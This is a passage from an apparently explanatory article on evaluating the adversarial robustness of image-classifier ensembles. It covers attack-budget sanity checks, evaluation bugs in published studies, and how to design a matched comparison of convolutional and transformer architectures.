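- With a very large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If every pixel can move by half its range, an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey. One of the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues broke had reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its code applied logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable.
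- The tests should include attacks that work in different ways. PGD and its close variants tend to fail together, so an ensemble that resists three of them has passed little more than one test.
- The perturbations must stay within the budget, because an attack can also look too strong.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) made and corrected an error of this last kind in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They studied a defence that combines classifications from a single network's intermediate layers at several noisy resolutions. Attacks on it produced perturbations that resembled the target class, which had seemed a convincing sign of robustness. An early version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. After they fixed it, their attacks still reduced robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 from 62%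 to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Any perturbation within the budget that fools an ensemble proves that the ensemble is vulnerable on that image, even if the attack that found it isn't theoretically sound. For example, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a majority-vote ensemble by maximising the loss of the members' average probabilities. They knew that a higher loss need not change the majority vote, but the attack worked. The design of an attack matters only when the attack fails, because a better one might have succeeded.

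### A matched comparison

A fair test of architecture would compare pairs of convolutional networks, pairs of vision transformers, and pairs with one of each. All the networks would have the same training data, pretraining, input size and number of parameters. Otherwise, the effects of those factors could be confused with the effect of architecture, as with BiT and ordinary ResNets, which rarely shared weaknesses although both are convolutional.

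The members should also be equally accurate on ordinary images and equally robust when attacked alone. Matching robustness removes most of the conflict between measures. If every member fails at the same rate p, the conditional transfer rate is j/p, and both the correlation and error consistency equal

(j − p²) / (p(1 − p))

All of these measures rise and fall with the joint failure rate, so they must rank the ensembles in the same order. The gradient cosine could still rank them differently. Each member should fail on about half the images at the chosen budget, so that the joint failure rate has room to vary.

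Training different architectures the same way is hard, because a recipe that suits a convolutional network may leave a transformer undertrained. Researchers could train both architectures with each of two recipes, then measure how much the joint failure rate falls when only the recipe changes, when only the architecture changes, and when both change.

Every pair should use the same combination rule, and the attack should suit that rule. Each pair should also get the same attack effort, including the same search for good member weights. A mixed pair may need a longer search than a pair of similar networks, so researchers should increase the effort for all pairs until the results stop changing.

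Each architecture should be trained with several random seeds. Five convolutional networks and five transformers would give 10 convolutional pairs, 10 transformer pairs and 25 mixed pairs. But these 45 pairs come from ten training runs, so the margins of error should reflect variation between networks and should not be calculated as if the pairs were independent. Even without differences between seeds, a joint failure rate of 40% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

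The gain could be attributed to mixing architectures if joint attacks succeeded clearly less often against the mixed pairs than against either kind of single-architecture pair. If their success rate against the mixed pairs fell between the other two, a defender would do better to use two networks of the stronger architecture.
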